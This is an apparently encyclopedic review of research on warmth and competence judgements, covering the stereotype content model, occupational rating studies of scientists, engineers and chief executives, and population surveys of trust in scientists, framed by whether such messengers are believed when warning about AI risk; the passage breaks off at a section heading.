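# Warmth and competence perceptions of scientists and technologists as messengers

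## Warmth and competence in social judgement

A large body of research in social psychology finds that people judge one another mainly on warmth and competence. Warmth is the perceived goodness of a person's or group's intentions towards others, and competence is the perceived ability to carry those intentions out. People feel and act differently towards each combination of the two, such as a neighbour who seems kind but incompetent. Since around 2000, psychologists have also used warmth and competence to describe stereotypes of whole groups, including occupations. People have often seen scientists, engineers and chief executives as competent but been less sure of their motives. Some AI researchers and company founders now warn publicly that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Do listeners doubt their motives, and does that doubt weaken the warning? Most of the research relevant to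 these questions uses terms from the stereotype content model.

Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008), in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, give a practical reason why people judge others on warmth and competence rather than, say, energy or good looks. Anyone who meets a stranger needs to know what the stranger intends, and then whether the stranger can carry it out. A hostile person is dangerous, rather than just a nuisance, if they can act on their intentions.

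The evidence goes back to 1946, when the psychologist Solomon Asch gave people a list of traits describing a capable person that also included either "warm" or "cold". Readers pictured someone wise when the list included "warm" and someone sly when it included "cold". In later work on people whom the raters knew, warmth accounted for 59% of the variation in overall impressions and competence for 29%. People also seem to judge warmth first. After seeing a face for a tenth of a second, they judged trustworthiness more consistently than competence.

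Some of the finer details are less certain. Cuddy and colleagues describe an asymmetry in which one unfriendly act changes an impression of warmth more than one friendly act does. *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* reports an attempt to reproduce this with several targets at once, which found little evidence of it.

### The stereotype content model

*A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, 2002) extended the two judgements from individuals to groups and proposed a cause for each. Warmth depends on perceived competition. If a group seems to gain at everyone else's expense, people conclude that its members mean harm, or are at least looking after themselves. Competence depends on perceived status. If a group's members have prestigious jobs, money and degrees, people conclude that they are able, because people tend to assume that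 position follows from talent and overlook luck and inheritance. Each cause affects only its own judgement, so high status should not make a group seem warmer.

People judge a group as high or low in warmth and high or low in competence, and each of the four combinations has a typical emotion. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2007), in *The BIAS Map*, later added typical behaviours. They distinguish active treatment, which is deliberate effort directed at a group (helping, harassing), from passive treatment, such as going along with a group or ignoring it. Perceived warmth determines whether active treatment helps or harms the group, and perceived competence does the same for passive treatment.

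| Perceived position | Stereotype | Emotion | Treatment | American example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High status, no competition | Warm and competent | Admiration | Help and association | The middle class |
| High status, competition | Competent but cold | Envy | Association, but attack under stress | Rich people |
| Low status, no competition | Warm but incompetent | Pity | Help mixed with neglect | Elderly people |
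| Low status, competition | Neither | Contempt | Attack and neglect | Welfare recipients |

To test the model, Fiske and colleagues had 73 students and 38 other adults, most or all of them from Massachusetts, rate 23 groups on five-point scales. The warmth items were "tolerant", "warm", "good-natured" and "sincere". Seven groups, including rich people, Asians, Jews and businesswomen, formed a cluster seen as competent but cold. The students rated this cluster 4.04 on average for competence and 3.12 for warmth.

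This coldness is mild and does not imply hatred, since a warmth score of 3.12 lies just above the midpoint of the scale. "Cold" here means that people rate the group as less warm than competent, and less warm than the cluster of housewives and elderly people, which averaged 3.62. "Warmth deficit" is a useful name for either gap, as long as the writer specifies whether the group's warmth is below its own competence or below the warmth of comparable groups.

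The data strongly supported the status half of the model. Across the 23 groups, the students' average ratings of status and competence correlated at 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. Fiske and colleagues argue that the two scales still measure different things, because the status items concern jobs, income and schooling, while the competence items concern traits.

The predicted link between competition and warmth had weaker support. Competition and warmth correlated at −0.68 across the group averages, but the mean correlation was only −0.22 when the researchers calculated it separately for each student. Averaging over many raters smooths out their differences and makes the correlation look stronger. In the 20 samples from outside the United States that Cuddy and colleagues review, the correlations calculated person by person averaged 0.77 for status and competence and −0.17 for competition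 and warmth. In three out of ten samples, the competition link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

Cuddy and colleagues attribute this to their questionnaire, which covered competition over money and power but not over values. *Social–Structural Antecedents Come Forward to Elicit Envy to Distant Out-Groups* (2021) makes that explanation less convincing. It measured competition as fear of assimilation, a threat to a way of life, and found no link with warmth either. It suggests that leaving out *material* threat may explain the result. Both explanations may be right, but for now the step from competition to coldness is the weakest part of the model.

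Experiments give that step some support. A correlation can't rule out that people first decide a group is cold and then infer that it must be competing. In one experiment that Cuddy and colleagues describe, students read about an invented ethnic group that would soon arrive in the United States. Some learned that the group took power and resources from others in its home country, others that it shared them, and the experimenters also varied the group's status. Competitiveness lowered only the warmth that students expected people to see in the newcomers, and higher status raised only the competence.

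### Why envy, and what happens to advice

Envy requires someone above you who has what you want. They are competent, so you hold them responsible for their success and can't dismiss it as luck. They are also cold, which means they aren't on your side and you can't share in their success. If they were warm, the same success would make you proud, as when the home team wins.

This makes envy a mixed emotion that includes respect. Fiske and colleagues asked 55 undergraduates (50 of them women, so not a representative sample) about the feelings that 24 groups arouse. The competent but cold cluster scored 2.58 out of 5 for envy, and no other cluster scored above 1.57. The envied cluster also scored 2.82 for admiration, slightly more than the students' own groups and society's mainstream ones.

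Behaviour towards groups seen as competent but cold is mixed as well. Cuddy and colleagues report a telephone survey of 571 American adults, covering 20 groups. The more competent a group's stereotype, the more respondents thought that Americans cooperate and associate with it (a correlation of 0.77). The colder its stereotype, the more they thought that Americans attack it (0.55). Envy itself predicted attack only weakly, and a follow-up study found that anger mediated the link. Cuddy and colleagues' explanation is that people trade with an envied group in good times but turn on it when society is under strain, as when customers looted the shops of successful minorities.

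None of these scales concerns taking advice, but Fiske extended the work to that question in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences* (Fiske and Dupree, 2014). The paper argues that, to be credible, a speaker must seem to have both the knowledge to be accurate and the motivation to be truthful. A reputation for competence meets only the first condition. "People do believe we have the knowledge," Fiske told a forum of scientists and communicators, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Matter of Trust*, but "our intentions are not necessarily trusted". She said people suspect scientists of wanting to win research money, hurt corporations or show superiority. On this account, competence might even backfire, because a capable adversary can do more harm than an incompetent one. Cuddy and colleagues cite work in which people paid special attention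 to competent behaviour when it came from someone they thought immoral.

A hypothetical case shows how the steps fit together. The small apple growers in a valley share one river. A large fruit company buys land upstream and begins pumping water from the river. Its agronomist, Dr Varga, has a doctorate and exceptionally healthy trees. One spring she tells the growers that a blight is coming and that they should uproot their oldest trees.

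The growers rate her low on warmth because the company competes with them for water and would benefit if fewer apples were grown locally. Her doctorate and her trees convince them that she is competent, so they envy her: they want her yields and resent that she has them. They copy her pruning dates and buy her rootstock, because both cost little and work whatever her motives are. They don't uproot their own trees, because that makes sense only if she is telling the truth. When a drought comes, their envy turns to anger, and somebody wrecks the company's pumps.

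If the growers' own cooperative employed her instead, her status would be the same but the competition would be gone. The growers would admire her and remove the old trees, even though nothing about the blight had changed.

The case also suggests a limit on the theory. The growers could check the pruning advice themselves, so her motives hardly mattered. Motives matter most when the listener has to take the speaker's word and could lose a lot by doing so.

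### Is warmth one thing or two?

Suppose Dr Varga still works for the company but starts coming to the harvest dance, and she turns out to be funny and remembers the children's names. Would anyone then uproot a tree?

The main dispute about the model is whether warmth should combine sociability (being friendly and likeable) with morality (being honest, fair and sincere). Fiske and colleagues acknowledge that their four warmth items mix the two. Cuddy and colleagues defend this by arguing that the traits are correlated. In one study they cite, participants rated 300 trait words on a range of concepts, and two broad factors captured almost 90% of the variation. One factor combined morality with communal traits, and the other combined competence with individualistic traits.

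Critics argue that warmth combines two qualities that people distinguish when making important judgements, morality and sociability. In *Group virtue*, Leach, Ellemers and Barreto (2007) found that people's ratings of their own groups formed separate factors for morality, sociability and competence, and that participants considered their group's morality more important than the other two. *Moral traits dominate group impression formation* associates sociability with cooperating and connecting with others, and morality with the correctness of someone's conduct. *Once Dishonest, Always Dishonest* reviews evidence that moral information influences overall impressions more strongly than sociability or competence does, and also has more influence on whether people approach and help someone or keep away.

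The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Friendly people are often honest, so friendliness and honesty will correlate across a long list of groups, but people can still recognise someone who is charming and dishonest. Whether people judge the two traits separately may depend on the evidence they have. *Understanding trait impressions from faces* (2022) suggests this for photographs, which provide less evidence than a record of behaviour does. Some studies of photographs separate the two judgements, while others find them nearly identical.

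The evidence suggests that trust depends more on morality than on friendliness. In *Partner perceptions during brief online interactions shape partner selection and cooperation* (2025), people chatted briefly online and then chose partners for joint tasks. They preferred highly moral partners more strongly when the task depended on trust than when it depended on skill, where they favoured competent partners. *Multiple Reputations* (2024) also points out that some tasks reward a competent partner and others a warm one. Morality therefore doesn't matter most in every task, and much of the evidence for its importance comes from people judging their own group or a possible partner, which is quite different from listeners judging an expert on a stage. If the finding does apply to experts, the harvest dance will make Dr Varga popular but won't get the trees felled. A study that averages ratings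 of "friendly" and "sincere" can also report a gain in warmth that comes entirely from friendliness.

Researchers who study trust use different terms. In *Constructing and influencing perceived authenticity in science communication*, Saffran, Hu and colleagues (2020) describe a standard account from research on organisations that divides trustworthiness into ability (which they call expertise), benevolence and integrity. Ability is the same as competence, while benevolence (concern for others' interests) and integrity (honesty) overlap heavily with warmth.

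The dimensions of trust only partly match those of warmth. Integrity corresponds closely to morality, but benevolence is closer to the basic definition of warmth, good intentions, than to morality or sociability. A doctor who hides a grim prognosis out of kindness shows benevolence without integrity, and one who discloses it with no concern for the patient shows the reverse. Sociability has no counterpart in the trust scheme, so a survey of benevolence and integrity does not measure whether people find scientists likeable. Nor does a low likeability score show that people think scientists are dishonest.

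### When a gain on one side costs something on the other

Judgements of warmth and competence are often linked. When people compare two targets, seeing one as more competent tends to make them see it as less warm, and vice versa. Psychologists call this the compensation effect. In the usual experiment, participants read about two invented groups, one of which behaves far more competently, while the information about warmth is much the same for both. They then rate the less competent group as warmer.

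Cuddy and colleagues cite an explanation from the psychologist Charles Judd and colleagues, who described the pattern in 2005. Social norms discourage people from disparaging anyone on every quality, particularly in a comparison, so they give whoever they rate lower on one quality a better rating on the other. National stereotypes closely fit this pattern. When people in seven European countries rated the 15 states then in the European Union on warmth and competence, no country scored high on both or low on both. Germany and the United Kingdom scored highest for competence and lowest for warmth.

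The opposite pattern is the halo effect, in which a good impression on one quality spreads to the other. It tends to appear when people judge a single target, since there is no second target to balance it against. Haste may also cause it. In Fiske and colleagues' first study, most students linked competition with coldness, but about 20 weakly linked it with warmth. The researchers suspect that these students rushed through the 598 ratings and gave the groups they liked higher scores on everything.

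Because of these two effects, seeming warmer might make a speaker look somewhat less expert in a televised debate, where the audience can compare them with an opponent, but somewhat more expert in a solo lecture.

### Whose opinion, and of whom?

Fiske and colleagues asked respondents how each group is "viewed by society" and told them that their personal beliefs were of no interest. They did this because people are reluctant to admit prejudice and because the theory is about shared stereotypes. The instruction seems to have worked. The answers of white women, white men and members of minorities differed in only 8% of 280 comparisons, as one would expect if everyone was describing the same public reputation.

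But a group's reputation can differ from people's own attitudes towards it. A respondent can report that society finds rich people cold and still be very fond of several. A group can even have a reputation for coldness that few people privately believe, if most people overestimate how much others dislike it. Someone who wants to know whether listeners distrust a speaker has to ask for their own view, which may differ from an equally accurate report of the speaker's reputation.

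A stereotype of a group also differs from an impression of a person. Stereotypes depend on how the group is labelled. Black Americans as a general category fell in the middle of the early maps of warmth and competence. When Fiske and colleagues split the category, Black professionals scored as competent but cold, and poor Black people scored low on both qualities. The label "scientist" could easily cover a similar range of stereotypes. Once a particular person begins to speak, the audience can also judge them by their voice, manner and visible stake in the matter.

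The same two causes seem to affect how people judge individuals. In a pair of experiments that Cuddy and colleagues describe, students played a game for money with a partner they had never met. In one version, the experimenters assigned the roles of boss and subordinate by shuffling cards in front of the students. Students still rated the "boss" as more competent, and they rated a partner they had to compete against as less warm than one on their own team. When the experimenters asked whether the set-up of the game had influenced these ratings, the students said no and attributed the ratings to the partner's character.

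## Rating studies of scientists, engineers and executives

Psychologists study the reputations of occupations by asking people to rate a list of jobs. In one well-known study, scientists and engineers were among the groups rated competent but cold. Later studies used larger samples, and some scored honesty separately from friendliness. Participants in these studies rated scientists more favorably than the word "cold" suggests, but this was not true of chief executives.

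### Forty-two jobs

Fiske and Dupree asked adults online to rate typical American jobs on warmth and competence, and to report the emotions the jobs arouse. More than 100 volunteers rated 42 jobs, according to Live Science's *Americans Respect (But Don't Always Trust) Scientists*. As in most research on the stereotype content model, respondents reported how they thought American society viewed the jobs rather than their own views.

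Fiske and Dupree then sorted the jobs into clusters with similar ratings. Scientists and researchers fell into the competent but cold cluster, along with engineers, chief executives, accountants and lawyers. Doctors, nurses and teachers were rated both warm and competent. Dishwashers, garbage collectors and prostitutes scored low on both, while writers, police officers and bus drivers scored near the middle. No job fell into a warm but incompetent cluster, though Vice reports that Fiske and Dupree thought unemployed people might belong there.

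According to COMPASS, an organisation that trains scientists to communicate, a chart that Fiske showed at a colloquium put professors in the warm cluster with doctors and teachers. Many professors are scientists, so the same person might seem warmer when called a professor than when called a scientist. Perhaps "professor" makes people think of teaching, which benefits someone else, while "researcher" suggests a person pursuing their own project. The survey didn't test this, and "professor" also brings to mind people who aren't scientists, such as historians.

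The warmth score in this study combined friendliness, trustworthiness and good intentions, so a job could score low because people find its members awkward or because they think them dishonest. Fiske and Dupree concluded that scientists have earned respect but not necessarily trust. That conclusion goes slightly beyond the ratings, which can't separate perceived awkwardness from perceived dishonesty.

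### The motives of climate scientists

In their second poll, Fiske and Dupree asked 52 online participants to rate, from 1 to 5, eleven possible motives climate scientists might have for arguing that human activity is largely responsible for climate change. Some were flattering, such as wanting to save humanity, and others were hostile, such as wanting to lie with statistics, hurt big corporations or pursue a liberal agenda.

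Three of the good motives (educating the public, saving humanity and saving the environment) averaged 4.35, Live Science reports. The distrustful motives averaged 2.16. Live Science compares this with a midpoint of 2.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5 is 3, so distrust was further below the midpoint than the comparison implies. Vice mistakenly presented 2.16 as a low score for trust rather than for distrust.

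The idea that climate scientists want more government money for their research scored 3.58, well above the other distrustful motives taken together. Participants seem to have thought that climate scientists want both to save humanity and to get grants. These beliefs are compatible, just as most people trust a doctor who expects a salary. A money motive damages credibility if listeners think it leads scientists to exaggerate, but the poll didn't establish whether the people who suspected the motive also doubted the science.

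The poll is weak evidence for anything more precise. Its 52 participants were slightly more educated and more liberal than Americans in general, which probably made their answers about climate scientists more favorable. Fiske and Dupree describe it as a poll about public attitudes, so some answers may be guesses about what other people think. Nobody asked the same questions about chemists or economists. Live Science reports the suggestion that people distrust climate scientists less than scientists in general, but this compares answers to two different questionnaires.

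### Splitting warmth in two

In *Social evaluations of scientific occupations*, Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2022) tested the "cold" label with separate scales for sociability and morality. Their four studies had 1,441 participants. First, 300 people in the United Kingdom had five minutes to write down every scientific occupation they could think of. Chemists, biologists and physicists came up most often. The researchers kept the 35 most frequent answers, added the general term "scientist", and asked 411 other British participants to rate six occupations each, chosen at random. They then repeated both steps in the United States, with 303 and 427 people. The British and American lists were nearly the same.

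The rating scales ran from 1 to 7. "Competent", "intelligent" and "skilled" measured competence; "likable", "warm" and "friendly" measured sociability; and "honest", "sincere" and "trustworthy" measured morality. In the British ratings, scientific occupations averaged 5.88 for competence, 5.20 for morality and 4.61 for sociability.

Warmth was rated lower than competence, as Fiske and Dupree found, but sociability accounts for about two thirds of the gap. Even the average sociability rating is above the scale's midpoint of 4. The results may also differ from the earlier study's because Gligorić and colleagues asked participants for their own view of an average member of each occupation, not for the occupation's reputation.

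The averages also hide large differences between kinds of scientist. Participants rated those who work with wildlife as the most sociable and moral. They rated computer scientists and data scientists as less sociable than other scientists and about average in competence. Occupations rated higher in competence tended to be rated lower in sociability (correlation of −0.47). This resembles the compensation effect, but it could just as well reflect a belief that physics attracts socially awkward people.

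Participants also rated how good an example of a scientist each occupation was, from 0 to 100. These ratings correlated strongly with perceived competence (0.88), and perceived kindness and honesty did not help predict them after accounting for competence. This suggests that people see competence, but not the other two qualities, as part of what makes someone a scientist.

### What a cluster can and cannot show

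Both research teams used cluster analysis, which groups occupations with similar average ratings. One common version starts with each occupation in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups.

Cluster analysis doesn't show that the groups exist in people's heads. It divides a smooth spread of points as readily as it finds real clumps, and the researcher has to decide how many groups to keep. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that any number from two to six was defensible in their British data. They chose six because it was the best number by 10 of the 30 statistical criteria they consulted, more than for any other number. In the American data, which used somewhat different scales, the most common result was five. One version of the analysis put zoologists outside the wildlife cluster. In the British data, "researcher" and "scientist" fell into different clusters, although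 Fiske and Dupree had found them in the same one.

Clusters also depend on which other jobs are on the list. If a survey covers scientists, lawyers, plumbers and shop assistants, and scientists land in the middle for warmth, adding a dozen caring jobs could move scientists into the "cold" group even if their ratings stayed the same. The boundaries between clusters don't mark a level of warmth below which people stop believing a speaker.

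About 70 people rated each occupation in the British study, so a new sample could easily move a borderline job into another cluster. Small online samples can still establish broad patterns that recur, such as scientists scoring higher for ability than for friendliness. They are much less reliable for ranking jobs with similar scores. They are also much less reliable for estimating what a whole country thinks, because participants volunteer for paid surveys and are not a random sample of the public.

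### Which ratings go with trust

The average ratings are therefore more informative than the clusters, and the best set comes from *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* (Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens, 2024). The researchers recruited 2,780 Americans online, and each rated four occupations, which gave nearly 250 ratings per occupation. The scales covered competence, assertiveness (seeming confident and able to lead), morality and "warmth". Since morality had its own scale, "warmth" here is close to sociability, although it also included an item on being caring. Participants then rated how much they trusted each occupation, from 1 to 7.

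The last column below comes from an additional influence-granting task. Participants imagined that they had complete power to solve a pressing and complex national problem. They divided 100 points among seven sources of advice according to how much they would value each one: the scientists in question, politicians, community leaders, citizens, friends, family and themselves.

| Occupation | Competence | Morality | Sociability | Trust | Influence points |
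|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoologist | 6.00 | 5.93 | 6.09 | 5.48 | 21.7 |
| Physicist | 6.34 | 5.45 | 4.29 | 5.33 | 28.6 |
| Medical researcher | 6.17 | 5.59 | 5.01 | 5.26 | 34.5 |
| Computer scientist | 6.26 | 5.24 | 4.08 | 5.05 | 24.9 |
| Climatologist | 5.77 | 5.44 | 5.15 | 5.04 | 28.3 |
| Data scientist | 6.13 | 5.34 | 4.24 | 5.02 | 32.0 |
| Psychologist | 5.76 | 5.56 | 5.48 | 4.89 | 22.6 |
| Economist | 5.70 | 4.68 | 4.04 | 4.28 | 24.1 |
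| Political scientist | 5.26 | 4.30 | 4.10 | 3.71 | 18.4 |

Computer scientists had the second-lowest sociability score of the 45 occupations. The exact rank means little, because economists, computer scientists and statisticians were within 0.06 points of one another, about the size of the sampling error. But people clearly see these three groups as less sociable than most scientists. Computer scientists also had the fourth-lowest morality score, though at 5.24 it was still well above the midpoint of 4.

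Scientists who seem less sociable aren't necessarily trusted less. Participants trusted physicists more than psychologists, although they found psychologists far more sociable. The two least trusted occupations, political scientists and economists, also had by far the lowest morality ratings.

The same pattern appears among people rating a single occupation. Gligorić and colleagues calculated how strongly each quality predicted trust, holding the others constant. Participants who rated an occupation one standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread) higher for morality trusted it 0.44 standard deviations more. The figure was 0.19 for competence, 0.08 for sociability and 0.05 for assertiveness.

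On this evidence, Gligorić and colleagues revise Fiske and Dupree's proposal that scientists lose trust by lacking warmth, arguing that morality is the part of warmth that matters. Their morality scale included the word "trustworthy", which would make a link with trust almost automatic, but they found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis without that word.

The method may understate how much sociability matters for trust. On its own, sociability correlated with trust at 0.43, nearly as strongly as competence did (0.53). Its contribution fell to 0.08 alongside the other ratings, mainly because people who found an occupation sociable usually found it moral too. Sociability may add little, but if people partly infer morality from it, holding morality constant removes some of its effect. Ratings taken at one sitting can't show which is true, and Gligorić and colleagues call for experiments.

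Their results do strengthen the case for measuring the qualities separately. A statistical model with four qualities fitted the ratings well, while one with only two (competence combined with assertiveness, and morality combined with sociability) fitted badly. The questionnaire's layout may have contributed to this result, because each quality had its own page, which could have encouraged participants to give similar answers within a page and different ones between pages.

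#### Trust when the subject is contentious

Morality predicted trust especially strongly for climate scientists and for those who study politics and the economy, and more strongly for pharmacologists than for geographers. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people examine a scientist's character more closely when the subject is contentious or affects their own lives. The strength of the link varied modestly across occupations, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 around the average of 0.44, so morality would still have predicted trust in geographers.

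In the later study, doubts about competence went with about the same loss of trust across occupations. In their 2022 paper, the same researchers had speculated that people might distrust virologists mainly for incompetence ("they don't know anything about the virus") and geneticists mainly for immorality ("they are playing God"). The later finding offers little support for the idea about virologists.

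#### Whom people would consult

Scientists received 25.5 of the 100 points on average, more than any other source of advice. Citizens received 18.1 and politicians 7.5. Morality and competence again predicted how many points participants gave, but less strongly than they predicted trust (0.14 and 0.10). Sociability made no detectable difference. Together, the four ratings explained 44% of the variation in trust and 9% in influence.

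Some of that drop is probably an artefact, because participants gave the ratings and the trust score on similar seven-point scales, which tends to inflate the link between them. The points, by contrast, also depended on how much participants valued their friends, their family and their own judgement.

Data scientists ranked 36th of 45 for trust but fourth for influence. People may consult an expert they don't especially trust if the expertise looks useful. The study's mediation analysis fits this explanation, since trust accounted for 73% of the link between morality and influence but only 42% of the link between competence and influence.

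The task has limits that matter for warnings. Gligorić and colleagues did not specify the problem, and they acknowledge that participants may have been thinking of COVID-19 or climate change. That would explain why medical researchers and epidemiologists received the most points. The task also involves requested advice. A warning is often unsolicited and comes from someone who wants the listener to give something up, and the listener may then think harder about that person's motives.

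### Honest, but capable of something terrible

Scientists' high morality ratings contrast with the mad scientist of films and novels. In 2016, the psychologists Bastiaan Rutjens and Steven Heine published *The immoral landscape?*, which tested whether people associate scientists with immoral acts. According to a summary by Gligorić and colleagues, it found that people see scientists as generally honest and trustworthy but associate them with severely immoral behaviour. The association is strongest for violations of moral purity, which are acts that people find degrading or disgusting even when they harm nobody.

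The two findings can both be true, because an average rating describes the typical scientist, while the association concerns who might commit an extreme act. Someone can think that nearly all scientists are honest and still, on reading about a grotesque experiment, picture a scientist behind it. *The (im-)moral scientist?*, a 2022 follow-up by Rutjens, Niehoff and Heine, found that the association depends on how researchers measure it and frame the question. It also found that people judge publicly funded scientists more favourably than privately funded ones, which is relevant to technologists because many of them work for companies.

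Researchers use "stereotype" to mean either beliefs about a group's warmth and competence or a mental picture, such as the white man in a lab coat whom children have drawn for decades when asked for a scientist. *Stereotypes and social evaluations of scientists are related to different antecedents* (2024) measured both in two studies with 1,091 participants and found only a slight correlation between them. Religious people and those more immersed in Western culture held the mental picture more strongly. People with right-wing politics rated scientists lower on qualities such as competence and warmth.

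Higher ratings of scientists were associated with more trust in them, while the common picture of a scientist was associated with less interest in a scientific career among people who didn't resemble it. A campaign that shows more women in laboratories might therefore attract recruits without making people more likely to believe scientists' warnings.

Participants in the study of 45 occupations leaned slightly liberal, and about 61% had a degree. If right-wing respondents rate scientists lower, a politically balanced sample would probably have given scientists somewhat lower scores, but the order of the occupations wouldn't necessarily have changed.

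### Engineers, programmers and chief executives

Studies of scientific occupations leave out engineers and business leaders, but He, Kang and colleagues (2019) included both in *Stereotypes at work*. They asked 55 Americans to list as many jobs as they could in three minutes, merged similar answers and kept the 60 most familiar jobs, with "unemployed" as a comparison. Another 1,046 Americans then each rated five or six of these jobs based on how they thought most people view them. Between 80 and 90 people rated each job.

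The warmth and competence ratings correlated at 0.55, which He and colleagues treated as a halo effect and removed statistically. Their warmth score measures how much warmer a job seems than its competence rating would predict, and their competence score makes the same adjustment for warmth. A score of zero means that a job seems about as warm, or as competent, as expected.

| Occupation | Competence | Warmth |
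|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Teacher | −0.14 | 0.61 |
| Professor | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Engineer | 1.01 | 0.25 |
| Scientist | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Computer programmer | 1.02 | −0.27 |
| Chief executive | 1.56 | −1.26 |
| Lawyer | 1.39 | −1.64 |

Fiske and Dupree's cold cluster looks rather different in these figures. Engineers and scientists seem about as warm as expected, or slightly warmer. The adjustment raises the expected warmth of jobs that seem competent, so the unadjusted warmth of engineers and scientists was probably above the average for all the listed jobs. Chief executives and lawyers seem far colder than expected. Professors are again rated warmer than scientists, which supports the suspicion that the job title affects the ratings.

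The adjustment exaggerates some contrasts. A job that seems cold gets a higher adjusted competence score than a warmer-seeming job with the same unadjusted rating, so chief executives rank highest for competence partly because they seem cold. The adjusted scores also can't be compared directly with those from the other studies. But the gap between scientists and chief executives is too wide to come from the method alone, and putting both groups in one "cold" cluster hides it. Raters also disagreed more about chief executives' warmth than about scientists'.

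He et al. also happened to test Fiske and Dupree's guess about unemployed people. Raters scored them low on both warmth (−1.16) and competence (−1.48), which puts them with the groups that arouse contempt, not pity.

Polls about honesty give similar results for engineers. Gallup regularly asks Americans to rate the honesty and ethics of different professions. Fortune (2024) reports that engineers ranked near the top, with dentists and veterinarians, while people in sales and government ranked poorly. Gallup's *Americans' Ratings of U.S. Professions Stay Historically Low*, based on a December 2024 poll, reports that three in four Americans rated nurses highly and 61% rated grade-school teachers highly. These questions cover only morality, so engineers could rate well on them and still seem unsociable.

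Some of the coldness people see in these jobs may come from stereotypes about who holds them. He and colleagues compared their ratings with American employment statistics and found that jobs with more women seemed warmer (a correlation of 0.32), while jobs with more Asian workers seemed more competent (0.44), which matches common stereotypes of women and of Asian people. In those statistics, women made up 21% of computer programmers, 13% of engineers and 28% of chief executives, against 95% of childcare workers, so raters who are asked about "programmers" may partly be rating men. Stereotypes of a job could also affect who enters it, and He and colleagues think that both happen.

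### The missing occupations

None of these studies covers AI or machine-learning researchers. The lists came from jobs that ordinary people could name, and AI researchers evidently didn't come to mind often enough to be listed separately. The 2024 study of 45 occupations reused the American list from 2022, so it omits them too. The closest substitutes are computer scientists, data scientists and programmers. If AI researchers resemble them, people would see them as very competent, fairly honest and not especially friendly.

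That is a guess, and it could be wrong in either direction. Someone who hears "computer scientist" may picture a university lecturer or the person who repairs the office network, neither of whom builds technology that people fear. AI is also contentious, and if the pattern that Gligorić and colleagues found applies here, trust in the people who work on it may depend more than usual on whether they seem moral.

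The studies don't rate technology founders either. "Chief executive" is the nearest job, but it covers the heads of banks and supermarkets as well as software founders. The ratings from He and colleagues suggest that if a programmer founded a company and became its chief executive, the change of title might lower their adjusted warmth score from −0.27 to −1.26. Jobs that involve leadership, persuasion and risk also tended to seem colder, although that link was weak (−0.23) and could be due to chance. These surveys measured only how people see job titles, so a well-known founder may be able to offset some of the loss.

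## Population surveys of trust in scientists

Fiske and Dupree concluded from the ratings of about a hundred volunteers that scientists have earned respect but not necessarily trust. Population surveys partly support this claim, since people rate scientists' ability above their honesty and goodwill. But they still rate scientists' honesty and goodwill fairly well, and scientists rank near the top in American polls that also ask about other prominent groups.

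### Four scores from 68 countries

Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) scored these qualities separately in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Between November 2022 and August 2023, they gave 71,922 people the same questionnaire, nearly all of them online. They set quotas for age and gender, then weighted the answers to match each country's mix of ages, genders and education levels.

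Twelve questions measured trust, covering competence, integrity, benevolence and openness (here, willingness to listen to other people's views). The scale ran from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral.

| Quality | Mean | Distance below competence | Favourable answers to one of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | – | 78% think scientists are qualified |
| Integrity | 3.58 | 0.44 | 57% think most scientists are honest |
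| Benevolence | 3.55 | 0.47 | 56% think most care about people's well-being |
| Openness | 3.33 | 0.69 | 42% think scientists pay attention to others' views |

Overall trust averaged 3.62, and no country's average fell below the midpoint. The three qualities other than competence averaged 3.49, so the competence score doesn't account for this result.

The gap between competence and the two qualities closest to warmth is moderate, at a little over half a standard deviation, and mostly reflects undecided respondents. The favourable share drops by 21 percentage points between the question about qualifications and the one about honesty. About 15 of those points shift to the midpoint of the scale, and only 6 to the view that most scientists are dishonest.

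Part of the gap may come from the wording of the questions. Being qualified is almost part of what "scientist" means, whereas people have to judge whether scientists are honest. People might rate nearly any profession higher for its qualifications than for its concern for others. Cologna and colleagues didn't ask about other professions, so their data can't show whether a gap of 0.47 is unusually large. They also didn't ask whether scientists are friendly, the quality on which scientists did worst in the occupation ratings.

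The survey's averages are more reliable than any ranking of countries. The twelve questions grouped into the same four qualities in every country, but statistical tests did not show that people in different countries use the scale in the same way. A score of 3.5 may therefore reflect different levels of trust in Japan and Brazil. The survey also excluded everyone who failed an attention check, including about a quarter of those who reached the second one. If the excluded respondents were less trusting, the published averages are slightly too high.

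### Awkward, superior and mostly not cold

In January 2019, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 4,464 American adults whether various phrases describe most research scientists well. According to its *Wave 42 January Final Topline* (2019), 29% said that "cold" does and 67% said that it doesn't, while 43% said that "socially awkward" does. Americans are apparently more likely to see research scientists as awkward than as uncaring.

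Pew repeated several of the phrases in October 2024, and Tyson and Kennedy report the results.

| Phrase | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 89% | 89% |
| Skilled at working in teams | 72% | 71% |
| Honest | 71% | 65% |
| Focused on solving real-world problems | 75% | 65% |
| Good communicators | 54% | 45% |
| Feel superior to others | 43% | 47% |

Scientists' reputation for intelligence did not change over those five years, which included the COVID-19 pandemic. Their reputation for honesty slipped, as did the belief that they work on problems that matter to other people, so most of the decline was in perceived warmth. Still, about two in three Americans called research scientists honest in 2024, which hardly suggests a lack of trust.

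Pew regularly asks how much confidence people have in a group "to act in the best interests of the public". This question is about intentions, so it is also closer to warmth than it looks. In October 2025, 77% of Americans had at least a fair amount of this confidence in scientists (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026, *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*). Pew Research Center's *Wave 182* (2026) gives the answers for other groups.

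| Group | At least a fair amount of confidence |
|---|---|
| Medical scientists | 79% |
| Scientists | 77% |
| The military | 76% |
| Police officers | 70% |
| School principals | 70% |
| Religious leaders | 56% |
| Journalists | 47% |
| Business leaders | 36% |
| Elected officials | 28% |

In the rating studies, scientists and chief executives fall into the same cluster, rated as competent but cold. But on this question, scientists are 41 points ahead of business leaders.

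### Colder than nurses, and still trusted

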